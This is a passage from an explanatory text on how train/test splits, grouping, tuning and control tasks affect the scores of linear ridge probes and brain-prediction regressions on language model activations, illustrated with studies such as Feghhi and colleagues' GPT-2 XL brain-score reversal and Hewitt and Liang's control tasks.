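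### Brain scores that reversed

The best-documented real case uses the same method, ridge regression on a language model's activations, to predict brain activity. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it explained all the variance that was not due to noise. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain is also built to predict the next word. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues) reanalysed the same three datasets.

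The main dataset comes from two experiments in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The first had 96 passages of four sentences and nine participants. The second had 72 passages of three or four sentences and six participants. The scanner recorded one image per sentence, so each row is a sentence and each sequence is a passage. For each sentence, Feghhi and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the passage up to and including that sentence and added up the activations of the sentence's tokens. They then fitted a separate ridge regression for each point in the brain's language areas.

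Earlier studies of this dataset had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, which brain researchers call a shuffled split. When Feghhi and colleagues did the same, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best and its middle layers worst. When they kept each passage's sentences in the same set, the middle layers scored best. Across the 48 layers, scores from the two splits were negatively correlated (−0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second), so a researcher using the shuffled split to find the most brain-like layer would have picked one of the worst by the other split.

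To find out what raises scores under a row split, they built a set of features with no language in it. It has one column per sentence. A sentence's row has its largest value in its own column, smaller values in the columns of neighbouring sentences from the same passage, and zeros everywhere else. These features are essentially the activations of the coin-flip example with some smoothness over time added. In both experiments, the features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did under a row split.

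They also accounted for most of what GPT-2 XL predicted. The table shows this share for both passage experiments and for the second dataset. In that dataset, electrodes on the brain's surface recorded activity in five people as they read 52 separate sentences word by word.

| Recordings | Correlation between layer scores under the two splits | Share of GPT-2 XL's row-split score that the language-free features also explain |
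|---|---|---|
| Passages, first experiment | −0.93 | 82% |
| Passages, second experiment | −0.76 | 63% |
| Separate sentences | 0.62 | 57% |

Splitting by row affected the electrode recordings less, possibly because the activity electrodes measure varies faster than blood oxygen. It most affected the third dataset, which consists of fMRI images taken every two seconds while people listened to stories. Neighbouring rows there are closer in time than in the passage experiments, where sentences came eight seconds apart. Under a row split, the language-free features had an R² more than 100 times that of GPT-2 XL. With whole stories held out, GPT-2 XL predicted no better than the mean.

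Some of the brain activity that the language-free features predict is a real response to language, because sentences in a passage are related in meaning. But a person's brain activity also drifts for reasons unrelated to the text, and under a row split, predicting that drift raises a model's score too.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more than 40 models and three methods of combining the tokens in a sentence. When the two passage experiments were combined, the reversal held for all three methods, with correlations of −0.60, −0.86 and −0.85. Under a sequence split, the language-free features scored zero, as their design guarantees. GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero in the passage data, so its activations predict something about new passages.

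Two of the 2021 study's main conclusions did not hold when the data were split by sequence instead of by row. Models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, no longer consistently outperformed models that read in both directions. Among models that take context into account, the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity was statistically significant in six of twelve tests under a row split but in none under a sequence split. A row split therefore raises scores for some layers and models more than others, which makes it unreliable even for comparing them.

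Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that used row splits, only one of which clearly reported it. The practice is not typical of the field, since only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had split this way. In *Open reviews*, a published review of a draft of the paper, Nastase (2025) agreed that shuffled splits are wrong for such data but warned against generalising from three small and rather unusual datasets. Other groups have found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction in larger datasets with longer, more natural stories. The final paper accordingly limits its conclusions to the three datasets.

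Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), who present *LITcoder*, a software library for this kind of regression, later found the same inflation in fMRI recordings of people listening to a 56-minute story and to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. Assigning time points at random gave substantially higher scores than holding out continuous stretches. Scores fell further when they also removed the rows next to the boundaries.

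Splitting by block doesn't remove every confound. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) used blocked ridge regressions throughout and compared eight language models with controls such as random features that change as slowly over time as the models' features. Positive scores were widespread, but in two sets of recordings from electrodes in or on the brain, the language model outperformed its controls in only 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and scoring measure.

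### Scores below chance

Leakage can also make a score too low. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts what a language model remembers. The training data contained two versions of each example, one with a conflict and one without. When Yen split the 852 activations at random by row, the probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, the accuracy was 0.56.

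The two versions of an example are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe predicts the training row's label for the test row, which is always wrong. In a variant of the coin-flip example, suppose the activations encode only which pair a row belongs to, and one member of each pair has the label +1 and the other −1. In an 80/20 row split, about 80% of test rows have their partner in the training set. With λ = 1 the shrinkage factor for such a pair is ½, so when the true label is −1 the probe predicts +½. The squared error is 2.25, compared with 1 for predicting the mean. For the remaining test rows, the probe predicts the mean. Overall, R² is about −1, and accuracy is about 10% if the remaining rows are classified at random. If we split by pair instead, R² is 0.

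The activations are equally uninformative in both examples, but the labels within a group are related differently. A row split inflates the score when rows from the same group tend to have the same label, and deflates it when they tend to have opposite labels.

The damage from a row split also depends on the layer. With the pairs kept together, Yen's probe reached an accuracy of about 0.88 at its best layers, because the activations there distinguish the two versions well. At a layer with a weak signal, the probe can learn little except which example a row comes from. A row split can therefore exaggerate the differences between layers, and Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer.

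Below-chance scores can arise without matched pairs. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about Peru, five true and five false. If a random split puts all five true ones and three of the false ones in the training set, the probe learns to associate "Peru" weakly with "true". The two statements left for testing are both false, so this association pushes the probe towards the wrong answer. Because the full dataset is balanced, a surplus of one label in the training set always leaves a surplus of the other in the test set. Accuracy well below chance on held-out rows is therefore a reason to check the split before concluding anything about the network.

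### When grouping changes little

Some probes score almost the same under either split. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong answer in an earlier step. They trained a linear probe to tell the corrupted versions from the clean ones. For five model variants, the probe's AUC was at least 0.99 when versions of the same problem could fall on both sides of the split, and it changed by at most 0.003 when all versions of a problem were kept on the same side.

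In this dataset, identifying a problem does not reveal its label, because every problem appears both clean and corrupted. If the probe had relied on identifying problems, the ordinary split should have lowered its score, as it did for Yen's pairs. The corruption was apparently so easy to decode from the activations that the probe could predict the label without identifying the problem.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied probes and other detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. In their main benchmark, 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. Restricting the test to cases with unfamiliar rules made almost no difference (the two AUCs were 0.962 and 0.956). The study's main finding was that deleting the rule, or replacing it with another, barely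 changed the detectors' accuracy. The detectors were hardly using the rule, which suggests why having seen it before didn't help much. A score that stays stable when the test groups are absent from training therefore does not show that a probe reads what its designers intended.

A third case concerns properties that change within each document. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examined internal "timers" for language switches and topic changes in a text. It located a plane in the activations for each timer, removed it, and measured how much of the decoder's above-chance performance disappeared. The loss was 84.5% for language and 58.4% for topic when different documents were used to find the plane and fit the decoder. It was 81.4% and 53.6% when different sentences from the same documents were used. These figures are ratios,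 so inflation in the scores could partly cancel out, which makes them weaker evidence than an unchanged accuracy would be.

A researcher can check beforehand whether the split is likely to matter by replacing the activations with group identity alone, as in the coin-flip example, and fitting the ridge probe under a row split. If R² is near zero, group identity gives the probe little advantage. A high R² is a sign that a row split would inflate the probe's score, and a clearly negative R² is a sign that it would lower it. For labels that change slowly within a sequence, the smoothed features from the brain studies are a better test. But splitting by sequence takes so little effort that it is the sensible default even when R² is near zero in this check.

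### Choosing the blocks

The researcher should assign every row to a group before splitting the data, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. A group should include all rows that share something that could reveal the label. For text, a group is usually a document and any near-copies or paraphrases of it. In Yen's data, it is both versions of an example. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) studies brain recordings in which several people heard the same words, sometimes more than once, so it groups recordings by what people heard rather than by who heard it.

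A sequence split can keep every test topic represented in the training set, which is one argument given for row splits. The passages in the fMRI experiments covered 24 topics, with three or four passages each. Feghhi and colleagues never held out more than one passage per topic at a time, so the probe always trained on other passages about the same topic. To show that a probe works on unfamiliar topics, researchers have to keep whole topics out of training. Nastase lists stricter tests that brain researchers have used, including test sets that share no words with the training set and predictions for new people. An ordinary sequence split doesn't control for shared words. Holding out whole countries or centuries is a different test, which measures whether a probe works on countries or centuries it wasn't trained on.

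A single long text has no natural boundaries, so the researcher has to cut it into continuous blocks. The tokens on either side of a cut are still adjacent, so the researcher also has to drop some rows there. The number depends on how quickly the label changes. If the label has a 1 in 20 chance of switching at each token, the chance that it has not switched is 36% after 20 tokens and 5% after 60. A gap of 60 tokens would then be enough for the label, and would remove only a small share of the rows if the blocks were thousands of tokens long.

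Holding out whole blocks may not fully separate the training and test activations. In the story experiments, GPT-2 XL could read up to 512 tokens of context, so activations well inside a test block still drew on training text. Restarting the network's context at each block boundary fixes this, but it leaves the first tokens of every block with little context, and a researcher may want to drop them.

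### Tuning inside the training blocks

Choosing λ by leaving out single rows, the default in scikit-learn's ridge routine, can give a bad λ even when the final test is split correctly. Suppose there are 80 training sequences of 50 tokens. All the tokens in a sequence have the same activation, a random vector of 40 numbers, and the labels are coin flips again. Leaving out one token leaves 49 identical ones in the training set. With almost no penalty, the leave-one-out R² is about 0.5, and it falls as λ rises, so the procedure picks the smallest λ available. On new sequences that probe has an R² of about −1, although predicting the mean would give 0. Leaving out whole sequences would have led to a large λ and a score near 0, so in this case the mistake makes the final score too low.

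The standard solution is nested cross-validation, which repeats the grouped split inside the training data. In the first passage experiment, Feghhi and colleagues held out 12 of the 96 passages in each of eight outer rounds. They ran seven inner rounds on the other 84, each holding out a different 12 to compare values of λ. They then refitted the regression on all 84 with the best λ and scored it on the 12 outer passages, which they had not used to choose λ.

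The layer is a tuning choice too, so choosing it on the test data can inflate its score. If 48 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would exceed the true score by about 2.2 standard errors on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller. Hadidi and colleagues picked GPT-2 XL's best layer on the test data to match the 2021 study. To keep the comparison fair, they also picked the best of 48 degrees of smoothing for the language-free features in the same way. Choosing on validation data instead gave nearly identical results. Sadhu and colleagues avoided the problem by using 40% of their cases to fit the probe and separate 20% shares to choose the layer, set the decision threshold and run the final test. They also kept rows with the same text in the same part.

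The means and standard deviations used to scale the features should also be computed from the training blocks alone. In the draft that Nastase reviewed, Hadidi and colleagues standardised the features over all rows before splitting them, but they corrected this in the published version. Scaling over all rows usually leaks much less than splitting by row, since the means of the test activations contain no labels, but avoiding it has no downside.

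### Scoring and confidence intervals

An overall R² for several rounds of testing can be either the average of the rounds' R² values or a single R² calculated from the squared errors pooled across all rounds. Hawinkel and colleagues recommend pooling, and both brain studies use it. The two results can differ greatly when there are few test blocks. Suppose the probe's squared errors in one round add up to 60, against 100 for predicting the training mean, so R² is 0.4. In another round, the test labels lie close to the training mean, and the probe's squared errors add up to 6, against 2 for the mean, so R² is −2. The average of the two is −0.8. Pooling gives 1 − 66/102, or about 0.35, because the second round contributes only a small part of the total error.

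The uncertainty of the score depends mainly on the number of blocks. The test set in the coin-flip example has 1,000 rows but only 20 independent labels. For an accuracy near 50%, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 3 percentage points either way if the rows were treated as independent, but about 22 points if calculated from the 20 sequences. A probe that scored 60% would therefore look highly significant if the rows were treated as independent, even though that score is well within the range expected by chance.

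A block bootstrap gives an interval for the pooled score without assuming how the rows in a block are related. The researcher draws whole test blocks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, recalculates the pooled score, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Since the probe stays fixed, the interval does not include the variation from fitting it on other training blocks. The interval is also rough when there are only a few blocks, such as the eight stories in the brain data.

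The right unit to resample is the one that would be new if someone repeated the study. Jia averages each participant's runs and then resamples participants, because a person's electrodes and repeated sessions are not independent evidence. Sometimes the choice hardly matters, as when Yen resampled by the person a claim was about. The 67 positive claims in one comparison concerned 63 different people, so resampling by person changed the AUC interval only from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

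Significance tests need the same adjustment. Hadidi and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL added anything to simpler features by comparing squared errors sentence by sentence. Errors within a passage are correlated, so this test is too likely to show an improvement. They therefore repeated the test after averaging the errors within each passage, which reduced the sample in the first experiment from 384 sentences to 96 passages.

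## Words, templates and topics that both sides of the split still share

A sequence split puts each document entirely in the training set or the test set, but different documents still share many words. Suppose a part-of-speech probe must label "dog" in a test document. The training documents almost certainly contained "dog" too, labeled "noun". If the activation identifies the word, the probe can recall the label it learned for that word without finding anything that nouns have in common. A high score then shows only that the representation identifies words, as nearly any representation of text does.

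Ridge regression memorises frequent words most thoroughly. Suppose each activation has a 1 in the position for its word and 0 everywhere else. Nouns are labelled +1 and other words −1, and the two are equally common at every frequency. The s² for a word is then n, the number of times it occurs in the training documents, and the probe predicts n/(n + λ) times the correct label. At λ = 10, it predicts 0.9 times the label for a word that occurred 90 times, 0.5 times the label for one that occurred 10 times, and 0 for a new word. On new documents, R² is therefore 0.99 for tokens of the first word and 0.75 for tokens of the second, although the activations contain no grammatical information.

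### Seen and unseen words

Static embeddings make memorisation especially easy, because every occurrence of a word has the same vector. Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, showed this with networks that translate from French. They gave a random half of the vocabulary one label and the rest another, then trained classifiers to predict the label from the static embeddings. A linear classifier was right 86% of the time and a nonlinear one 98%. Each embedding had only 1,000 numbers, too few for a linear classifier to memorise arbitrary labels for all 30,000 words, but it probably memorised mainly the small share of words that make up most of any text.

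To prevent this, Bisazza and Tump divided the vocabulary into two sets of 15,000 words. They trained each classifier on tokens from one set, scored it on tokens from the other, and averaged the results over five random divisions. Classifiers trained on static embeddings then predicted tense, number and gender no better than always giving the most common answer, while those trained on the network's contextual activations still did clearly better. Without the vocabulary split, researchers could easily have concluded that the embeddings encode French grammar.

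With contextual activations, dividing the vocabulary doesn't separate the words completely. The activation of a training word also carries information about its neighbours, which may belong to the test vocabulary. A researcher could instead score the probe on whichever test words happen not to occur in the training data. But those are mostly rare words, so a lower score on them may be due to their rarity. Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, propose a measure that avoids both problems:

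1. Divide the training sentences at random into a "seen" half and an "unseen" half.
2. Train the probe on the seen half only.
3. Apply the probe to the test sentences.
4. Count a word as seen if it occurs in the seen half but not in the unseen half.
5. Count a word as unseen if it occurs in the unseen half but not in the seen half.
6. Calculate the probe's accuracy separately for seen and unseen words, ignoring all others.

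The words are split in half at random, so seen and unseen words are equally common on average. The difference between the probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words shows how much it gains from training on a word.

Rosa and colleagues applied the measure to part-of-speech probes on a network that translates from Czech to English. They repeated each experiment with ten random samples. The table gives the gap between seen and unseen words in percentage points.

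| Representation | Probe | Gap, 50 training sentences | Gap, 1,000 sentences | Gap, 30,000 sentences | Accuracy on unseen words, 30,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings | Linear | 24.1 | 14.2 | 5.4 | 88.0% |
| Static embeddings | MLP | 21.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 94.2% |
| Contextual activations | Linear | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 95.9% |
| Contextual activations | MLP | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 96.1% |

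With 50 training sentences, the linear probe on static embeddings labelled 98.5% of seen words correctly but only 74.3% of unseen ones. For contextual activations, the gap between seen and unseen words never exceeded 5 points, and for the linear probe it disappeared with the largest training set, 30,000 sentences. This is encouraging for ridge probes on language models, which are linear and usually trained on contextual activations, though some have less training data.

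Rosa and colleagues conclude that the more flexible probe memorises more. Their figures support this for contextual activations, but for static embeddings the MLP had the smaller gap between seen and unseen words at every training size, because it outperformed the linear probe by more on unseen words than on seen ones. The gap therefore measures how much a score depends on familiar words, which is not quite the same as how much the probe has memorised.

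The measure mostly covers rare words. If a word occurs in k training sentences, the chance that all of them land in the seen half is about (½)ᵏ, and the chance that all land in the unseen half is the same. A word in two sentences counts as either seen or unseen in about half of the divisions, but a word in ten sentences does so in only about one in 500. Words like "the" never count. Since a ridge probe memorises frequent words most thoroughly, a gap of zero does not rule out memorisation of common words. Rosa and colleagues consider the shortage of moderately common words a weakness. They are less worried about the most frequent ones, because sentences chosen to avoid such words would hardly be typical of the language.

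Language models also split many words into pieces, but the measure only tracks whole words. A probe that has learned that "-ness" ends a noun will do well on unseen words with that ending, and the researcher has to decide whether that counts as memorisation.

### Spelling variants and word pairs

A word can also be on both sides of a split in slightly different forms. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns a language model's last activation into a score for every possible next token. The matrix has one row of numbers per token, and the probes predicted from a token's row whether it belongs to a category such as nouns for animals. Each token appears only once in the data, but the vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front, and a random split can put these on different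 sides. Of the 3,249 test tokens that belonged to a category, 1,199 (37%) had such a variant in the training set.

He and colleagues then repeated the analysis with all variants of a word on the same side of the split. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the median balanced accuracy over 35 categories fell from 0.874 to 0.841. In the larger Pythia-1B, it fell by 0.060. One category in Pythia-160M, nouns for relations, stayed at chance (0.500) throughout training. It had only 24 tokens from 14 words, and its score under the original split had come entirely from spelling variants.

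The median did not show this failure, so small categories are worth checking individually. The study's main conclusion, about when the categories become readable, still held because the two splits typically gave scores within 0.005 of each other early in training. Perhaps the network had not yet learned to give variants of a word similar rows.

Some properties belong to a pair of words, such as whether one names a kind of the other, as "robin" does for "bird". To test a probe for such a property, both words have to be absent from the training data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on this relation. The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when only the general word was new, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new.

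Cao and colleagues therefore divided the words themselves into training and test words, and discarded every pair that had one of each. If a quarter of the words are test words, this discards about 3 in 8 random pairs and leaves only about 1 in 16 for the test set. Their probes did poorly on all six relations. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.27 after they subtracted the score of the same probe on random vectors. The strict split may not be the only reason, since some relations were far rarer than others in the data and the two words always came from different sentences.

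### Shared templates

Researchers often generate probing data from templates, which give them control over every word. To test whether a model represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, He and colleagues combined the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight endings, producing 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". They kept all prompts with the same noun on the same side of the split, so the probe had to classify nouns it had not trained on, but the endings occurred on both sides. A high score therefore shows that the probe works for new nouns in familiar phrases. Testing it on other sentence structures would require holding out a template.

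Data from a single template can also be too easy. In another of their tasks, each prompt named two people, one of whom gave the other an object. The probe had to tell whether the recipient was named first or second. He and colleagues kept each pair of names on one side of the split, but a probe on an untrained Pythia-6.9B still reached an accuracy of 0.928. Every prompt followed the same pattern, so the answer depended only on which names appeared in a few fixed positions, and random weights may preserve enough of that information for a probe to use. He and colleagues therefore do not attribute all of the probe's early success to learning.

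Templates distort the score more when they are correlated with the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and 80% of the true ones use one wording while 80% of the false ones use another. A probe that detects only the wording will be 80% accurate on new documents and new words, but no better than chance on a third wording that resembles neither.

Holding out a whole template would expose this. A researcher can also prevent it by writing items whose wording doesn't predict the label. He and colleagues did this in the task with two names by pairing each prompt with another that had the same tokens in a different order and the opposite answer. This removes the shortcut, but it does not show that the probe would work with other wordings.

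### When a stricter split changes the question

Anything the two sides share can inflate the score, which is a reason to hold out as much as possible. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared scores from several ways of splitting data with scores on newly collected text. Two of its seven tasks used linear probes with a ridge penalty on BERT, an early language model. One probe predicted which of a set of words a sentence contained, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The table shows the share of a random guesser's errors that each probe avoided.

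| Test sentences | Which word | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.527 | 0.808 |
| Only sentences longer than any in training | 0.232 | 0.695 |
| A cluster chosen to differ from the training sentences | 0.250 | 0.706 |
| Sentences from other books | 0.279 | 0.450 |

Assuming random guessing is right half the time on the swapped-word task, the probe's accuracy was about 90% with the random split but about 73% on new books. Even the harsh splits gave much too high scores on this task, though for word identification their scores were slightly below those on the new books. Across all seven tasks, the mean squared difference from the results on new text was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by length and 0.011 for splits by cluster.

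Søgaard and colleagues recommend testing on several new samples, or on several deliberately biased splits if new samples are not available. The choice of new sample can also affect the score, however. The other books came from the Gutenberg corpus, which contains mostly older works, so old-fashioned prose may explain part of the drop.

Ecologists have argued about a similar choice for years. They train models on measurements from some places and use the models to map quantities such as the amount of living plant material in a forest. Nearby places resemble each other, much as neighbouring tokens do. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend holding out whole blocks of land. They simulated 100 landscapes, trained a model on each, and measured its true error on the other 99. Random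 splits gave error estimates that were far too low, while blocks gave estimates much closer to the true error.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took a complete map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon, trained models on 500 of its cells at a time, and calculated the true error over the entire map. Random splits gave almost unbiased estimates when the training cells were spread over the whole area, but underestimated the error when the cells were clustered. Holding out distant cells overestimated the error in every case. Most of the map lay near a training cell, but these tests used only cells more than 350 km from the training data.

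These results are compatible because Roberts and colleagues measured error on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the rest of the same map. Roberts and colleagues also warn that holding out blocks can make a test too hard. If the held-out block contains all the cold places, the model has to predict for temperatures it never encountered in training. They accept random splits when a model will only be used for the places or individuals it was trained on.

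In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation with more sampling patterns. They argue that test points should be about as far from the training data as the places where the model will be used. Choosing test points this way gave reliable accuracy estimates except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region. In that case, every kind of cross-validation was too optimistic, including block cross-validation. They recommend limiting both the predictions and the accuracy estimate to conditions that resemble the training data.

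How to split the data for a probe depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. If the claim is that a probe can label parts of speech in new English text, a sequence split is appropriate. New text consists mostly of familiar words, so testing only on unseen words would underestimate the probe's accuracy. If the claim is that the network represents nouns in a common way, the test words have to be new, because otherwise the probe could succeed by memorising a list of nouns.

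A low score under a strict split is hard to interpret. English has so few articles that holding out "the" leaves a probe little more than "a" and "an" from which to learn the category. Holding out a topic can have a similar effect, because ridge regression ignores any direction along which the training activations do not vary, even one that carries information about the new topic. A linear probe may be able to read the property within every topic and still fail to transfer between topics.

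It often helps to make the split stricter in steps and compare the scores. Roberts and colleagues did this with a model of habitat preference in 43 elk. The model looked excellent when they split the elks' recorded positions at random, and clearly worse when they held out whole animals. Holding out animals whose home ranges did not overlap did not lower the score further, so overlapping ranges had not been inflating it. Similarly, if a probe scores the same whether whole documents or whole topics are held out, shared topics probably contribute little to its score.

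The table lists what a high score supports for each held-out unit. Every row except the first assumes that no sequence is on both sides of the split.

| Unit held out | What training and test data can still share | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Sequences, words, templates and topics | The probe can label further tokens in sequences it has partly seen |
| Sequence | Words, templates and topics | The probe works on new text of the same kind |
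| Word, with its variants | Templates, topics and surrounding words | The probe reads something that different words have in common |
| Template | Words and topics | The probe does not depend on the wordings it was trained on |
| Topic | Common words, templates and style | The probe works on subjects that were absent from training |

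## Control tasks and selectivity

Holding out words shows whether a probe works on words it could not have memorised, but it makes the test harder than labelling ordinary text. A researcher can instead keep the ordinary split and measure how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training each probe a second time on random labels.

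### A random label for each word

Their control task for part of speech gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often, and the word keeps its tag in every sentence. In their example, "the" and "ran" both get tag 10, "cat" gets 37 and "dog" gets 15. The network cannot encode these tags, because they have nothing to do with its training or with grammar. An activation can show which word a token is, but the probe has to store that word's tag in its own weights. High control accuracy therefore means that the activations make words easy to identify and that the probe has room to memorise their tags.

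Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the earlier example, the activations identified the word and contained nothing else. A ridge probe for nouns with λ = 10 had an R² of 0.99 on words that occurred 90 times in training. It would have the same R² if each word's label came from a coin flip, so its selectivity, calculated with R² instead of accuracy, is 0.

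Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical dependencies. The probe has to find the word that each word depends on, such as the noun that an adjective describes. For the control, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

### Results for ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two contextual layers on top of static embeddings. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated with its grammar. They used linear probes, MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and, for dependencies, a bilinear probe that scores every pair of words with a single matrix. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first contextual layer, and small mismatches come from rounding. The last two columns show selectivity with 40% dropout and with settings they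 picked to make the probes selective.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | With dropout | With picked settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
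| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLPs beat the linear probe by 0.1 points but were more than 20 points better at learning random labels, so the gain could easily come from the probe rather than the network. On dependency prediction, the MLPs gained 3 to 5 points, and they stayed ahead of the default bilinear probe even with settings that limited memorisation. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure.

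The linear probe also memorised many of the random labels. It gave 71.2% of tokens the right label out of 45, probably because a layer of 1,024 numbers leaves room to memorise the labels of many of the most common words.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labelled a singular name ending in -s, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate cues, being a name and looking like a plural, into a category that the network itself does not represent.

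### Which penalties limit memorisation

Hewitt and Liang tried five ways to restrict the probes:

- *Smaller probes.* Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its part-of-speech selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and cost 0.1 points of accuracy.
- *Dropout.* This was the most popular method at the time, but it made the part-of-speech MLPs slightly less selective. It did help the bilinear probe.
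- *Fewer training sentences.* With 1% or 10% of the data, part-of-speech probes became more selective, but dependency probes lost much of their accuracy.
- *Weight decay.* This penalises squared weights, as ridge regression does. The right amount worked well, especially for dependencies, but it was hard to know in advance what that amount was.
- *Stopping training early.* This had little effect on part of speech and some benefit for the dependency MLPs.

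The weight-decay result means that a ridge probe may still memorise a lot at the λ with the best cross-validated score. Memorised words improve predictions on new documents that contain the same words, so cross-validation does not penalise this memorisation. A researcher can instead compute the real and control scores over the whole range of λ. This takes little compute, because both sets of labels can share one singular value decomposition of the activations.

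### Two layers in opposite order

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer predicted part of speech better than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained contextual layer that mixed ELMo's static embeddings using random weights. These are the results for the linear and bilinear probes:

| Representation | Part of speech: accuracy | Part of speech: selectivity | Dependencies: accuracy | Dependencies: selectivity |
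|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

For part of speech, the first layer's accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. Words are apparently harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there benefits less from memorising a list. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore reflect easier access to words rather than a better representation of grammar. By accuracy alone, the second layer also looks hardly better than random weights. The same reversal appeared with the dependency MLP, where selectivity was −1.0 for the first layer and 1.4 for the second, but not with the bilinear dependency probe.

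This evidence does not show that the second layer represents part of speech better. Its accuracy on the real task is slightly lower, so it is more selective only because its control score is lower (65.2% against 71.2%). A layer can become more selective just by encoding less information about word identity, even if its grammatical information stays the same.

### What the control measures depends on the split

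In these experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared most of their words. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose words occurred in training, plus the share that can be guessed correctly from the rest. If 95% of test tokens have words that occurred in training and guesses on the other 5% are right 10% of the time, the limit is 95.5%. The closer a probe comes to this limit, the better it can memorise.

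If the researcher holds out words, every probe is at chance on the control task, however flexible it is, because a new word's random label is unrelated to anything in the training data. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus chance. A probe with 90% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no property would have a selectivity of 40 points whether it had a thousand weights or a billion. The same happens if each document or country gets one random label and the researcher holds out whole documents or countries.

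Selectivity can be even more misleading when the score is R². A probe fitted to random labels usually predicts new units worse than the mean would, which makes its R² negative. If the control R² is −0.2 and the real R² is 0.5, selectivity is 0.7, which is higher than the score it was meant to qualify. Reporting the two values separately is better.

A control task can measure memorisation under a sequence split only if its random labels are assigned to something that appears in both the training and held-out sequences, usually words. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) uses this kind of control for large language models, with 17 part-of-speech tags. It trains the control probe for the same number of steps as the real one. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so there are no training steps to match, and the two probes only need the same rows and λ.

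*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of ridge probes for detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark, includes random labels as a control to catch mistakes. A probe should predict these labels only at chance on held-out items. If it does better, information is leaking between training and test data, usually through the way the features were scaled or the folds were made.

### Labels that change along a sequence

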